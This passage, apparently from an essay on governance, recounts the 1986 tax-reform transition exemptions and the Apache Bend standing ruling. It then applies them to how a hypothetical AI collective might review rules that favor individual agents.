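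The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the influential win billions in special tax breaks* (1988) traced many such descriptions to the people and companies behind them. Congress's official estimate of the exemptions' cost was $10.6 billion, but the newspaper projected two to three times as much. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), which summarized the investigation, reported more than 650 exemptions. Some went beyond easing the transition and gave treatment that neither the old law nor the new one allowed.

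Taxpayers who had received no such relief challenged the rules in *Apache Bend Apartments v. United States*, but in 1993 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the rules were constitutional. It reasoned that the challengers had suffered no particular injury, since almost every other taxpayer could make the same complaint. Taxpayers who each bore a small share of the cost therefore could not sue over it.

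### Reviewing classes in an AI collective

When laws can't name their targets, factions fight over how to classify them instead, so the protection depends on who reviews the classes and what test they use. In an AI collective, reviewers could check whether a class is open to new members with the test described earlier, which changes agents' numbers one at a time. If the test tried only changes that could realistically happen within, say, the next month, it would expose both the 1960 census trick and the 37-year wait.

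That test could not show whether a class fits its purpose. Suppose A, B and C propose to give priority to agents that handle medical requests, and only A handles them. The rule might be a sensible way to deal with urgent work, or it might be a favor to A. The collective could follow Minnesota's principle by requiring stronger reasons for a class of one than for a class of four, and have someone who doesn't vote on the rule judge those reasons.

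The reviewer should also hear complaints about favors to other agents. If A's exemption takes a thousandth of a unit from each of 1,000 other agents, none of them has much reason to object, and a court that followed *Apache Bend* would refuse to hear a complaint from any of them. The collective could avoid this by letting any member request a review, or by reviewing every rule that benefits only a few members.
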